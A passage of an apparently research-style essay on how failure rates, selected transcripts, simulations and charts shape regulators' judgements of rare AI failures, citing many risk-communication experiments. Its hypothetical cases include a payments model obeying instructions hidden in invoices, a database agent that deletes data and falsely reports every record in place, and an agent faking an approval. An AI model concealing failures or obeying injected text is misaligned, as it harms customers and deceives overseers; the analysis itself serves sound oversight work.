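The second study by Lejarraga and colleagues is more relevant to catastrophic failures. Each quarter, the stock had a 2% chance of losing about 70% of its value. This lowered its average return to 0.72%, slightly below the deposit's, so a person who cared only about average returns would have avoided the stock. For each format, half of the participants had already invested for 20 rounds. The table shows the average share of their money that participants put into the stock after using each format.

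| Format | No earlier rounds | After 20 earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Written figures | 47% | 40% |
| Sampled returns | 52% | 54% |
| Graph of the distribution | 53% | 49% |
| Risk tool | 56% | 48% |

People who read the figures invested least in the stock, whether or not they had invested before. The written description did not mention the crash, so this may not be the usual description–experience gap, although it looks like one. The description gave the average return, the standard deviation and the range that would contain 95 of 100 results. For someone who divided £100 equally between the stock and the deposit, that range was £91.96 to £108.74, but a crash would have left them with about £65.

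Some readers probably noticed that the stock's average return, which included the effect of the crash, was lower than the deposit's. They can't have overweighted the crash, because they hadn't read about it. Someone learning from the returns could easily miss the crash's effect, since a run of 20 rounds has a 67% chance of containing no crash.

This is a reason to give the official the expected loss as well as the failure rate. A simulator showing her the payments model's typical results might not include the rare $50 million failure, whereas a table giving the deployment's expected loss of $5,000 would account for it. Unlike the investors, she would also need to know what that failure was, because many small mistakes could produce the same average.

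### Risking a larger carbon tax

*Climate Risk Communication*, by Dutt and Gonzalez, reports an experiment on a larger and more distant kind of harm. Eighty-seven participants at Carnegie Mellon University made eight choices between paying a carbon tax of $6 now and risking a larger tax later. The later tax was $18 or $36, with a 20% or 80% chance of being charged after 10 or 60 years. People who waited earned interest on a small bank balance. Participants' choices affected how much they were actually paid, at a tenth of the stated amounts.

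About half of the participants read the terms, and the others sampled freely from two unmarked buttons. Each year of delay took one second, so one draw of the later tax could take a full minute.

When the later tax had a 20% probability, people who sampled chose the gamble 71% of the time, compared with 68% for people who read the terms. When the probability was 80%, the figures were 34% and 40%. Dutt and Gonzalez conclude that sampling made people more responsive to probability. The averages are consistent with this, but the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two groups was larger than chance would produce.

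The formats differed more clearly in one of the eight problems, where the gamble carried a 20% chance of a $36 tax after ten years. With interest included, the gamble cost $1.11 on average and the safe option cost $1. Of the people who sampled, 66% took the gamble, compared with 42% of those who read the terms. Half of the samplers had tried the gamble only once, and a single draw has an 80% chance of missing the tax. Of the 37 samplers who saw the tax less often than its probability implied, 27 gambled, compared with two of the other seven.

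Sampling also made people less responsive to the size of the harm. When the probability was 20%, raising the tax from $18 to $36 reduced the share of readers who gambled from 77% to about 60%, averaged over the two delays. The share of samplers who gambled stayed at about 71%. Dutt and Gonzalez suggest that the wait and the growing interest distracted people from the cost. A simpler explanation is that many samplers never saw the tax, so they couldn't know how large it was.

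The official would have the same difficulty with a realistic simulator of the payments model. A run of 1,000 tasks would probably contain no failures, and in that case the official would see the same screen whether a failure cost $50,000 or $50 million.

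## Experiments on selected and vivid cases

A company that wanted the official to see a misdirected payment could print a transcript of one instead of using the simulator. Most transcripts in model cards and risk reports are likewise included because a staff member or an outside evaluator found them striking. Experiments with gambles are a poor guide to this practice because their participants could miss the rare outcome, whereas a reader of selected transcripts always sees it.

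Suppose the company runs a million test tasks and prints a failure if it finds one. It is practically certain to find one if the model fails on 1 in 10,000 tasks, and it still has a 63% chance if the model fails on 1 in a million. The first rate is 100 times the second, but it makes a printed failure only 1.6 times as likely. If the company instead printed a random sample of 100 transcripts, the sample would be about 100 times as likely to include a failure at the first rate as at the second. The printed failure shows the official that the model can fail, but she must learn how often from a number elsewhere in the report. She may give that number little weight once she has read the transcript.

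### Stories against statistics

Researchers in health communication have long compared stories about one person with statistics about many. In an early meta-analysis of 15 studies, Allen et al. found statistics slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.101, so the type of evidence explained about 1% of the variation in persuasion. Xu (2023) pooled 50 studies with 13,113 participants and found no reliable difference (correlation 0.016, 95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.045).

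An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, a meta-analysis of 61 papers, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat or a health issue. Another meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. An official might therefore accept the company's failure rate and still base her decision on the transcript.

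People also seem to use probabilities less when the outcome is unpleasant in itself. Lejarraga, Pachur and colleagues (2015), in *Decisions from Experience*, asked 90 students in Basel what they would pay to avoid side effects such as memory loss. The students then chose between risks of those side effects and, separately, between matching risks of losing the sums they had named. Those who read the odds chose the option with the better expected value 79% of the time for money and 64% of the time for side effects. Sampling the outcomes instead didn't help, and the figures were 70% and 56%. The medical choices fitted better with a rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome, whatever its probability. Upsetting photographs had a similar effect on the students in Warsaw who read the odds.

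However, a single vivid story doesn't always have much effect. In *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination*, a news story about parents whose child suffered a vaccine side effect did not, on its own, significantly affect any outcome except views on vaccination policy.

Most of this research measures which message persuades people more, not whether they end up with an accurate view of the risk. Experiments that gave people a rate and a set of cases together are more useful for assessing accuracy.

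### When readers get both the rate and the cases

In *The narrative bias revisited*, Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015) told 277 students in Erfurt about a vaccine against an invented disease. The students read that either 5% or 40% of vaccinated people had adverse events, and saw the same figure as a chart of 100 coloured symbols. They then read 20 short online forum posts, of which either one (5%) or eight (40%) reported an adverse event, depending on the group.

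The researchers asked about the risk in several ways and estimated how strongly each answer depended on the stated rate and on the posts. In the table, 0 means no influence, and the larger number in each row marks the stronger influence.

| Question | Stated rate | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an adverse event, in percent | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Probability, from "almost zero" to "almost certain" | 0.56 | 0.16 |
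| How risky is the vaccination? (a slider without numbers) | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| The same slider, after a question about probability | 0.51 | 0.16 |

About 96% of the students could still repeat the stated rate afterwards. They used it when asked for a probability, but relied more on the posts when asked how risky the vaccine was. When the researchers entered all three measures into one analysis, only perceived risk, as rated on the slider, predicted whether students intended to get the vaccine.

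The posts deserved much less weight than this. Suppose the 5% had come from a trial in which 50 of 1,000 people had adverse events. Even if the forum posts were a random sample of patients, adding their eight cases among 20 people would raise the estimate only to 58 in 1,020, or 5.7%.

The last row of the table is the most encouraging for report writers. Students who had just estimated a probability gave the stated rate about three times as much weight as the posts when they set the slider. An official who has to write down the failure rate before rating the risk might do the same.

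In a second experiment, with 464 online workers, Betsch and colleagues told everyone the rate was 20% and varied the posts. People judged the vaccine riskier when 40% of the posts reported an adverse event than when 10% did, but reading 20 posts rather than 10 made no difference. They seem to have treated the posts as a sample and worked out the proportion of bad cases, without giving a larger sample more weight. If readers of a model card do the same with an appendix that contains only failures, they will work out a proportion of 100%.

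Some obvious remedies did little to weaken the effect. It was about as strong when the stated rate came after the posts as when it came before them. It was also as strong among people who could have skipped the posts, 78% of whom chose to read them. People who did well on a test of numerical skill were less affected, so regulators may be less affected too if they have that skill.

### Whether the rate or more uneventful cases can correct the impression

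The forum posts could have contained information that the official figure missed. Jaramillo, Horne and Goldwater (2019), in *The impact of anecdotal information on medical decision-making*, ruled this out by taking the anecdote from the trial itself. Participants read that vitamin B-12 injections had worked for 87.3% of 1,000 people with chronic headaches. Some then read about Jamie, a member of the trial whose headaches had continued. Jamie was already included in the other 12.7%, so the story added no information about how well the injections worked. But people who read it rated the treatment as clearly less effective than people who saw only the statistic did.

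Adding a story about someone the injections had helped did not reliably restore belief in the treatment. In a third experiment, with 1,539 people, Jaramillo and colleagues added a chart of 100 figures and circled the one that represented the patient in the negative story. The chart raised belief in the treatment by about two-thirds as much as the negative story lowered it. But the increase was the same whether or not people had read the story, so the chart did not reduce the story's effect.

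One success and one failure misrepresent a treatment that works seven times in eight. A fairer test would present successes and failures in proportion to the actual rate. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, describes two studies of a hypothetical choice between bypass surgery, which helped 75% of patients, and angioplasty, a less invasive procedure that helped 50%. In the second study, 58% of the people who saw only these figures chose surgery. Among people who also read testimonials in the same proportions, with three successes in four for surgery and two in four for angioplasty, only 37% chose surgery. When the testimonials made surgery look no better than angioplasty, 34% chose it, which is not reliably different from 37%.

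Readers who see cases in proportion to the statistics therefore don't necessarily make the same choice they would have made from the numbers alone. Perhaps the one patient whose surgery had failed was enough to put people off a more serious operation. We can't be sure this was a mistake, because some readers may have learned from the testimonials what an operation involves.

Showing the rate in a picture has worked better. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, gave people the same kind of choice. With the cure rates in prose, 41% chose surgery after representative anecdotes and 20% after unrepresentative ones. With a chart and a short quiz about the rates, the figures were 38% and 44%, no longer a significant difference. But a chart can't fully solve the problem, since everyone in the Erfurt experiment saw one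 and the posts still affected their slider answers more than the chart did.

A warning may help too. *Effect of narrative reports about vaccine adverse events and bias-awareness disclaimers* (Betsch, Renkewitz and Haase, 2013) reports an earlier experiment with 458 people. Those who had read a disclaimer about the bias were less influenced by a simulated patient forum. The frequency of adverse events affected perceived risk most when people saw both the individual stories and a statistical summary, so combining the two formats can evidently strengthen a message instead of moderating it.

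A stated rate may correct so little partly because it has little effect on how risky something feels, even without any stories. *How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions* describes an experiment in which doubling the stated rates of fever, headache and rash explained only about 1% of the variation in perceived risk. *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives* reports a small experiment by Betsch and others in which the number of stories about adverse events explained 12%. The experiments differed in too many ways for the ratio to mean much, but the larger effect of stories fits the other results.

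These rates were all between 5% and 87%. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a set of examples that includes failures at their true rate would be far too long to read, so a company has to rely on the stated rate, a chart, or a sample that over-represents failures, along with the weights that correct for this.

### What readers remember a day later

Officials rarely decide as soon as they finish reading. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) tested the effect of a delay. For one product, participants learned how many reviews in a random subset were positive. For another, they read a single review with a description of what had happened to the customer. They then guessed whether a randomly chosen review of each product was positive, and guessed again a day later. Accurate guesses gave them a chance to win $30.

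At first the statistics changed people's guesses more than the stories did. After a day, the effect of the statistics had shrunk by 73% and that of the stories by 32%. Based on these averages, a story has the larger effect after a day unless the statistic's initial effect was at least two and a half times the story's.

The main cause was forgetting. A day later, people failed to recall the information correctly in 73% of cases when it was a statistic and in 39% when it was a story. The gap widened when participants had to keep track of more products, since one set of numbers is easily confused with another. Graeber and colleagues reduced the forgetting by asking people to imagine a typical review when they read the statistic.

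An official who compares several models over a few weeks has a similar task, except that she can look up the numbers again. The finding matters most for people who won't look them up, such as a minister who heard one briefing or a legislator who read a news report. They may remember that an agent faked an approval for its own code long after forgetting whether this happened in 1 or 10 of 122 runs.

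### Experiments with AI failures

People who read about one AI system's misconduct tend to think worse of other AI systems. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 Americans read about either a chatbot or a human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. Readers of the first version thought the assistant was more likely to act immorally, and they thought the same of its whole group (chatbots or human assistants).

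In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants judged a wider group. An AI's misconduct made people think worse of AIs in general, but a human's misconduct did not affect their view of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. People generalised more from an AI's mistake to other AIs than from a human's mistake to other humans.

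Similar results come from studies in which people used the systems themselves. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a "one bad apple" effect, where one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), five examples of misplaced confidence were enough to affect users' trust in a system over the long term. But when the system had been confidently wrong only on mathematics or only on trivia, users' trust in it differed between the two types of question.

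Some generalisation is reasonable because developers train their models in similar ways, so a failure in one is evidence about the others. It becomes a problem if the official reads a frightening transcript from a coding agent and then marks down a payments model that has never shown the same behaviour.

Other experiments measured changes in judgement more directly. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that shows warnings about AI risks inside a chatbot conversation. Users came to think the chatbot was correct less often, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. One participant still trusted chatbots fairly highly but was more aware of when an answer needed "a second look". Specific warnings may therefore change what people check without changing how much they trust chatbots overall.

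Views about catastrophe can shift further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's estimates of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe before and after an event at Harvard. The average estimate rose by six percentage points, although 54 people did not change theirs, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. An official who normally works on banking rules may be closer in knowledge to those 15 than to the experts.

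None of these experiments gave people real transcripts together with a failure rate and asked how likely the failure was. Readers of the sabotage story were also told that the assistant acted on purpose, which readers of a real transcript often have to guess. The vaccine experiments are therefore still the best evidence on how reading an example of a failure affects someone who knows the rate, even though their subject is further from AI.

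### The case for printing selected failures

A failure rate doesn't show what caused the failures, and the cause can determine whether the rate will last. Suppose two payments models each misdirect 1 in 10,000 test payments. One misreads blurred account numbers. The other obeys instructions hidden in invoices, and 1 in 10,000 of the test invoices contained such instructions. After release, the first model will probably keep failing at about the same rate. But once fraudsters discover the second model's weakness, they might hide instructions in 1 invoice in 100, which would raise its failure rate a hundredfold. An official who saw only the two rates would treat the models alike, but reading one transcript of a failure from each would show her the difference.

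The transcripts would also help her choose a safeguard, since a sharper scanner wouldn't protect against hidden instructions. Some claims don't depend on a rate. If a company argues that its monitoring would catch any attempt to conceal a failed payment, one transcript of a missed attempt would refute it.

Readers may need such examples because they start with wrong expectations about how a model behaves. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices and to predict what an AI would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose, and individuals tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had. An official who would phone the bank before sending $50 million to a new account may assume that the model would do the same. Reading a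 transcript in which it sends the money at once would correct that assumption. However, the experiment covered ordinary economic choices and did not test whether transcripts correct people's predictions.

A story can also legitimately change how bad a harm seems. The guide for decision aids mentions a study in which stories made adverse events seem less likely but more severe. Expected loss depends on both likelihood and severity, so an official who becomes more worried after reading a transcript may have learned something about the damage that the company's dollar figure didn't convey.

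However, a transcript provides only limited evidence about causes. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans using scenarios based partly on reported AI incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a system's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that began with the developer, such as problems in how it collected data. A transcript contains only the visible part of a failure. It can suggest a cause, but someone has to change the conditions and rerun the test to check it.

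### The case against

Whoever chooses the transcripts has a lot of control over the reader's impression. If the company found 100 failures and prints three, it can choose from 161,700 possible sets. A company that wants approval can pick three cases in which the model noticed its mistake and alerted the customer, while a critic with the same records can pick three in which it hid the mistake. Both could print the correct failure rate next to their selection, and the experiments suggest that the official's view of the risk would still depend on which selection they read.

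Showing people too few failures can also distort their sense of a risk. Haase, Schmid and Betsch (2020), in *Impact of disease risk on the narrative bias in vaccination risk perceptions*, told 564 people that 20% of vaccinated patients had adverse events, then showed them stories in which 5%, 20% or 35% did. Compared with the 20% set, the 35% set raised perceived risk and the 5% set lowered it, and people's intentions to get the vaccine changed accordingly. In the Erfurt experiment, stories had raised perceived risk more than they lowered it, so the two effects may not be equally strong. But a company can evidently make a risk seem smaller by presenting an accurate rate with too many uneventful cases.

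The researchers advise health communicators to provide many examples of safely completed vaccinations. This advice is reasonable when independent trials have established that a vaccine is safe and frightening stories are already circulating. But an AI developer that followed it would be using transcripts without failures to reassure a regulator about a product whose failure rate the developer itself had measured.

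Selection also creates a bad incentive for honest companies, because one that runs more tests finds more failures and has more to print. Cantarella, Cantarella and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in medical decision-making*, asked 748 people in Britain to rate medicines with different numbers of trials and reported side effects. The number of side effects influenced their choices even when the overall risk was the same, especially for vaccines. Readers of forum posts, by contrast, responded to proportions and ignored absolute numbers. The study designs may explain the difference. Each British participant rated all the combinations, while each reader of the posts saw only one set, and Betsch and colleagues note that people seem to neglect the total mainly when they compare cases directly.

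An official may therefore interpret a long list of failures more accurately when reading one company's report than when comparing two. In a comparison, as with METR's catalogue, the more open company could look more dangerous than a competitor with the same failure rate. If regulators make this mistake often enough, companies will learn to publish fewer failures, and officials won't be able to tell whether a company that reports none found none or left them out.

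## Formats for model cards and regulator briefings compared

Suppose the official's next case is an agent that maintains databases for other companies. In 1 of 10,000 tasks, it deletes data it should have kept and conceals the loss, for example by writing that every record is in place. It will carry out a million tasks a day. The developer could report this failure in any of six formats:

1. A verbal label: "The risk of concealed data loss is very low."
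2. A percentage: "The agent deletes data and conceals it in 0.01% of tasks."
3. A count at deployment scale: "We expect about 100 concealed deletions a day."
4. Five random transcripts, which will probably show routine work such as merging duplicate customer records.
5. A failure-enriched sample of ten transcripts with a concealed deletion and ten without, plus a note that the failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 tasks.
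6. A simulation in which each click runs one task and shows whether the data survived.

The table gives the chance that the official sees a failure, the mistake she would probably make, and the closest evidence for that prediction.

| Format | Chance of seeing a failure | Likely mistake | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | None | Estimate too high, effect on her decision unclear | Climate forecasts, with no phrase for risks this small |
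| Percentage | None | Ignoring the risk or exaggerating it | Insurance and gambles, mostly at 1% or more |
| Count at deployment scale | None | Rate per task seems too high | Charts of disease risk, down to 0.1% |
| Five random transcripts | 0.05% | Risk seems far too low | Arithmetic, and gambles with sampled outcomes |
| Failure-enriched sample | Certain | Risk probably seems too high, despite the stated rate | Stories about vaccines, at rates of 5% or more |
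| Simulation, 1,000 clicks | 9.5% | Too low for most users, much too high for a few | Gambles, and medical trials in which nobody could miss the harm |

The prediction for the random transcripts is the safest because almost every official will see five clean ones, so it depends little on how people weigh rare events. The other predictions extrapolate from experiments in which people usually chose between two options and saw simple results at once. In *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues (2023) point out that real results may arrive years later, come second-hand or not be numbers at all. A concealed deletion could have all these features, since the official might hear of it from an angry customer months afterwards. The paper also notes that people who sample outcomes in the laboratory tend to avoid options with a small chance of a large gain, while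 stock market investors seem to prefer them.

### How the details of each format matter

A developer can add a severity to a label or a percentage. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives one example as a matrix entry in words, "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and another that combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. For the database agent, the second kind of entry might state that concealed deletions occur in 0.005% to 0.02% of tasks and cost €1,000 to €100,000 each. The official could then calculate an expected loss of €50,000 to €20 million a day. That range is wide, but she can compare it with the cost of a delay, which she can't do with "unlikely" and "high".

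A count at deployment scale saves her some of this arithmetic, but it leaves out the 999,900 tasks a day that go well. Okan, Stone and colleagues (2020) studied a similar omission in *Probability Size Matters*. They told 1,810 Americans about an invented disease and showed them a chart of how many people in 1,000 would catch it, with numbers ranging from 1 to 400. Some charts showed all 1,000 people, while others showed only those who fell ill and gave the total in the title. People who saw only the sick thought the risk was greater and were keener on protection against it, especially when the probability was small. In a second experiment, people who saw only the sick also understood the size of the risk less well.

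However, the official's stronger reaction to "100 a day" may be reasonable. Participants in these experiments judged how likely a person was to fall ill, whereas she is responsible for all 100 deletions. She would be wrong to conclude that the agent fails on a large share of its tasks, but she could reasonably demand more safeguards because 100 customers a day will lose data, which she could easily have overlooked if she had read only "0.01%". A report that gives the count and the total together, as in "about 100 of the million tasks each day", should help her avoid overestimating the failure rate while still recognizing how many customers are harmed.

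The failure-enriched sample also leaves out nearly all of the 9,999 clean tasks for each failure and mentions them only in the note. Okan and colleagues' results, and the experiments in which stories influenced people more than a stated rate did, suggest that this would lead her to overestimate the risk. But no one seems to have tested an enriched sample that comes with its true rate and weights, so we can only guess the size of the effect.

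The impression a simulation gives depends heavily on what one click represents. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that a doctor would have to give 3,466 vaccinations for an even chance of seeing a side effect that occurs in 2 of 10,000 children. The agent's failure is half as common, so the official would need about 6,900 clicks for the same chance, and few people would click that many times. If each click instead ran a full day of deployment, she would see about 100 deletions per click, usually between 80 and 120. The same failure rate could therefore seem reassuring or alarming, depending on a choice the designer might have made for convenience.

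Concealment also makes failures harder to spot in transcripts. Even if one of her five transcripts contained a failure, the agent's closing message would report success, and she could easily miss it. The developer can also miss concealed deletions when it measures the rate. If its checks miss half of them, the true rate is 1 in 5,000 rather than the measured 1 in 10,000, and a percentage, a count and a simulation would all understate it by a factor of two.

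### A 1% chance of catastrophe each year

Now suppose experts judge that agents like this one have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, such as the permanent loss of a country's banking records. The developer can still use a label or a percentage, but a count at deployment scale no longer makes sense because there is only one country to count in. "One catastrophe a century" is a fair conversion, but it could sound as if the catastrophe were a hundred years away. Over a four-year term of office, the chance is 3.9%.

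A random sample of transcripts can't include a catastrophe that has never happened, and a sample enriched with failures would need invented ones. A detailed scenario might help the official see how the records could be lost. But it would also sway the official as a single vivid case does, without being evidence that such a case has occurred.

The simulation now draws its outcomes from a risk model instead of from the agent's behaviour. If the official runs 20 simulated years, she has an 82% chance of seeing no catastrophe. If she runs 1,000, she will see about ten, usually between four and 16. The output might be a list of numbered years, 990 without a catastrophe and ten with one, which would look much like a historical record.

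A real record of ten catastrophes in 1,000 comparable years would be strong evidence about the annual probability, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The simulated record provides no such evidence, because the program produced ten catastrophes only as a result of someone entering 1%. If they had entered 0.1%, it would have produced about one.

A long simulated record can also hide disagreement among the experts. Suppose five of them put the annual probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. A thousand simulated years would contain about one catastrophe under the lowest estimate and about 100 under the highest. A developer who simulates only the middle estimate will show the official about ten catastrophes. Five simulations side by side, each labelled with the expert whose estimate it uses, would be much harder to mistake for data. They would also let the official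 see that the average estimate, 2.9%, is nearly three times the middle one.

Real years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about how likely one is. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is 90% if the annual probability is 1% and 99% if it is 0.1%, so such a run barely helps to distinguish the two. People seem to take more comfort from quiet years than this evidence justifies. Hertwig and Wulff note that nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. They also cite a study of 1,300 settlements in which people moved back towards the river in the second generation after a major flood. It is unknown whether simulated quiet years would have a similar effect.

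Hertwig and Wulff add that research on the description–experience gap is "mute" when people have neither experience of a risk nor a valid description of its odds. The 1% is a description, but it may not be valid. If the experts can't defend it, the laboratory results don't firmly predict whether the official will worry too much or too little.

### Icon arrays, dot plots and animated outcomes

Some displays, such as icon arrays, fall between a number and a sample. An icon array is a grid in which each symbol stands for one case and a different colour marks the cases that go wrong. It shows every outcome at its true rate, so it can't leave out the failure by chance, as a random sample can. It is also much faster to read than a stack of transcripts.

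The most relevant experiment tested a much smaller probability than most of the research does. In April 2021, American health authorities paused a COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a dangerous blood clot in about 6.8 million doses. Two days later, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects*, gave 1,052 people the news. About half also scrolled through a million dots, one of which was red. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the news had made them much more averse to the vaccine, those who saw the dots averaged 0.53 and the others 0.66. In a second experiment with 851 people, the averages were 0.52 and 0.63.

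People responded similarly whether they read "0.0001% of people", "6 in 6.8 million people" or just "6 people". This is some evidence that it doesn't matter much whether a report states a failure rate as a percentage or a count, although six is a much less striking number than 100 a day.

Fansher and colleagues suspect that the red dot may not have mattered and that scrolling taught people how large a million is. In the second experiment, some participants saw a version that also had 10,000 green dots for the lives the vaccine would save. It worked about as well as the version with only the red dot. The researchers measured aversion, not accuracy. Less aversion was probably an improvement here because the vaccine's benefits were large, but the same display might make an official too relaxed about a failure that deserves attention. Listing all the outcomes also made a rare one count for less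 in the experiments with the 12-sided die.

Icon arrays don't always calm people. In *Too Worried to Judge*, participants found them easier to understand than written frequencies, and rated risks of 20% and 33% differently only when they saw the icons. But the icons also had more emotional impact. The two results are compatible if people respond to the amount of colour on the page, since a third of the icons marked bad outcomes in one study and only a millionth of the dots did in the other.

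*Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* summarises earlier research in which icon arrays often helped people recall and understand risks better than text alone. It also cites a systematic review that found bar graphs about as good. A bar graph would be useless for the database agent, because if a bar ten centimetres long represented all the tasks, the failures would take up a hundredth of a millimetre. A grid of 100 by 100 squares with one red square fits on a page. *Narrative visualizations* criticises such grids for presenting a final estimate without explaining where it came from. A sentence about the test could provide that explanation for a counted failure rate, but for the 1% chance of catastrophe, the reasoning behind the estimate matters more than the picture.

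Two other displays show a range of possible results. A quantile dot plot stacks a fixed number of dots along a scale, each representing an equal share of the probability. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation of random draws, one per frame. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) describes these animated plots in a discussion of how AI systems can convey their uncertainty.

Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, compared these displays with two conventional charts. Their 622 participants ran an imaginary sports team and saw the points it might score with and without a new player. They estimated how often the player would improve the score, and then decided whether to pay $1 million for the player in the hope of winning a $3.17 million prize. The average errors in the estimates, without a separate line marking each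 average, were:

- 8.6 percentage points with quantile dot plots
- 12.4 with smooth density curves
- 14.0 with animated outcomes
- 14.8 with intervals that contained 95% of the possible results

The display that produced the best estimates did not produce the best decisions. When the possible scores were close together, people who saw density curves made nearly unbiased decisions, while those who saw dot plots bought somewhat too often. When the scores were widely spread, people bought too often with every display. Many participants seem to have used a shortcut. Of the 442 who gave a usable explanation of their method, 62% mentioned only how far apart the two sets of scores looked, not how widely each set was spread.

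The animation did worse than one might hope, given that viewers only had to notice how often one team's score beat the other's. This fits with Ancker and colleagues' doubts about animated and interactive displays of health risks. They mention one study whose researchers called their website tool "cool but counterproductive" after people used it to draw their own chart of a risk and became worse at choosing the best treatment.

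Kale and colleagues tested probabilities between 55% and 95%, and neither display is suited to showing a rare failure directly. Each of their 20 dots stood for a 5% chance, so showing a 1 in 10,000 failure as a single dot would take 10,000 dots. In their animation, which ran at 2.5 frames a second, the failure would appear about once every 67 minutes. A dot plot is better suited to showing how unsure the developer is about a rate or a catastrophe probability. In a dot plot of the five experts' estimates, for instance, the official would see at once that one dot lay far to the right of the others.

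### The nearest tests with officials and with AI reports

A limited search found no experiment in which officials read about a rare AI failure in different formats. The two closest studies each have half of what such an experiment would need.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) used focus groups with 12 people to design a short card that sets out an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards in plain terms. Then 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public wrote an email for or against a proposed system, using either the card or a full impact assessment report. In all three groups, those who used the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is a good reason to put a short summary at the front of a model card. But a well-argued email can rest on a poor estimate of the risk, and the study did not test whether readers could tell a rare failure from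 a very rare one.

In the other study, *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues recruited 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators, at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. The policymakers first judged how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100. They then saw the main climate models’ forecasts for a particular path of emissions and judged the probabilities for that path. Everyone saw a line for the average forecast and a box that covered 90% of the forecasts. One group saw only these, another also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and a third also saw a dot for every model.

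Policymakers who saw every model were more likely to end up with estimates close to the forecasts. The one exception was warming above 4°C, the most extreme outcome and the one most like a catastrophe. This is encouraging for reports that show each expert's estimate as well as a range, but suggests the benefit may disappear for catastrophic outcomes, where an AI regulator would need it most.

Format also mattered less than what the policymakers already believed. 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly, and 18% did not change their estimates at all. Most of the rest moved towards the forecasts but stayed closer to their original views. An official with a firm opinion about AI may likewise barely respond to the developer's figure in any format.

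Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with 140 business students and found no effect of format. They conclude that researchers should test displays on the people who will use them. The advice is sensible, but the contrast supports it less than it seems to, because the student groups were smaller and could have been too small to detect an effect as large as the one among policymakers. The clearer difference is that the students moved closer to the forecasts than the policymakers did, though both had started with similar beliefs.

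### Reading time, secrecy and the power to choose

The formats also differ in how long they take to read. A label, a percentage or a count takes a few seconds. If the official needs 20 minutes to read a transcript properly, five random transcripts will take her nearly two hours and the failure-enriched sample almost seven. Reading the 30,000 transcripts that would give her a 95% chance of finding a failure would take about five years of full-time work.

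The enriched sample also requires a lot of testing. To find ten failures that occur once in 10,000 tasks, the developer has to run about 100,000 tasks and check the database after each one. A simulation takes little computation once written, but someone outside the company has to check that it uses the right failure rate, and the official may not have anyone who can.

Transcripts are the hardest format to publish. They can include customers' data, and others might learn from a transcript of a successful concealment how to get past the developer's monitoring. Under the EU's Code, developers must give the AI Office their full report, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The public version can be a summary that omits sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards. A regulator's briefing can therefore contain transcripts that the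 model card leaves out.

However, leaving things out can make readers trust a developer less. Participants in *RiskRAG* (2025), a study of how to write the risk sections of model cards, saw missing or unclear information as intentional. One of them, a developer, felt that a conventional report "was actually hiding information about its risks". If a company has a good reason to withhold ten transcripts, stating the number and the reason in the model card might prevent some of this suspicion.

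Whoever picks the format gains some control over the decision. Stone, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2016) found that a graph showing only the people harmed made readers more fearful and more averse to the risk but reduced their understanding of how large it was. A public health agency might accept that loss of understanding if it wanted people to protect themselves. A developer seeking approval for the database agent would prefer to report "0.01%" and five random transcripts, while a campaigner against it would prefer "36,500 concealed deletions a year" and a single transcript of the worst one, and both reports could be accurate.

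The EU's Code leaves much of the choice of format to developers, since it accepts risk estimates in words or numbers, although the AI Office can ask for extra random samples. A regulator could instead fix the format before anyone knows the test results, so that companies couldn't choose whichever format makes each result look best. But the regulator might have its own reasons for wanting a risk to look large or small, so it should base its choice on evidence about which formats lead to accurate judgements.

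### A proposed experiment

An experiment could supply that evidence by randomly assigning people to one of the six formats and giving them all the same decision. Acting as officials, they would choose whether to let a database agent start work now or delay it for three months while the developer fixes the fault. Every group would be told what a concealed deletion is, that each one costs $10,000 on average, that the agent handles a million tasks a day and that the delay costs $30 million. Only the information about how often the failure occurs would differ between groups.

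Each person would decide about three agents, in random order:

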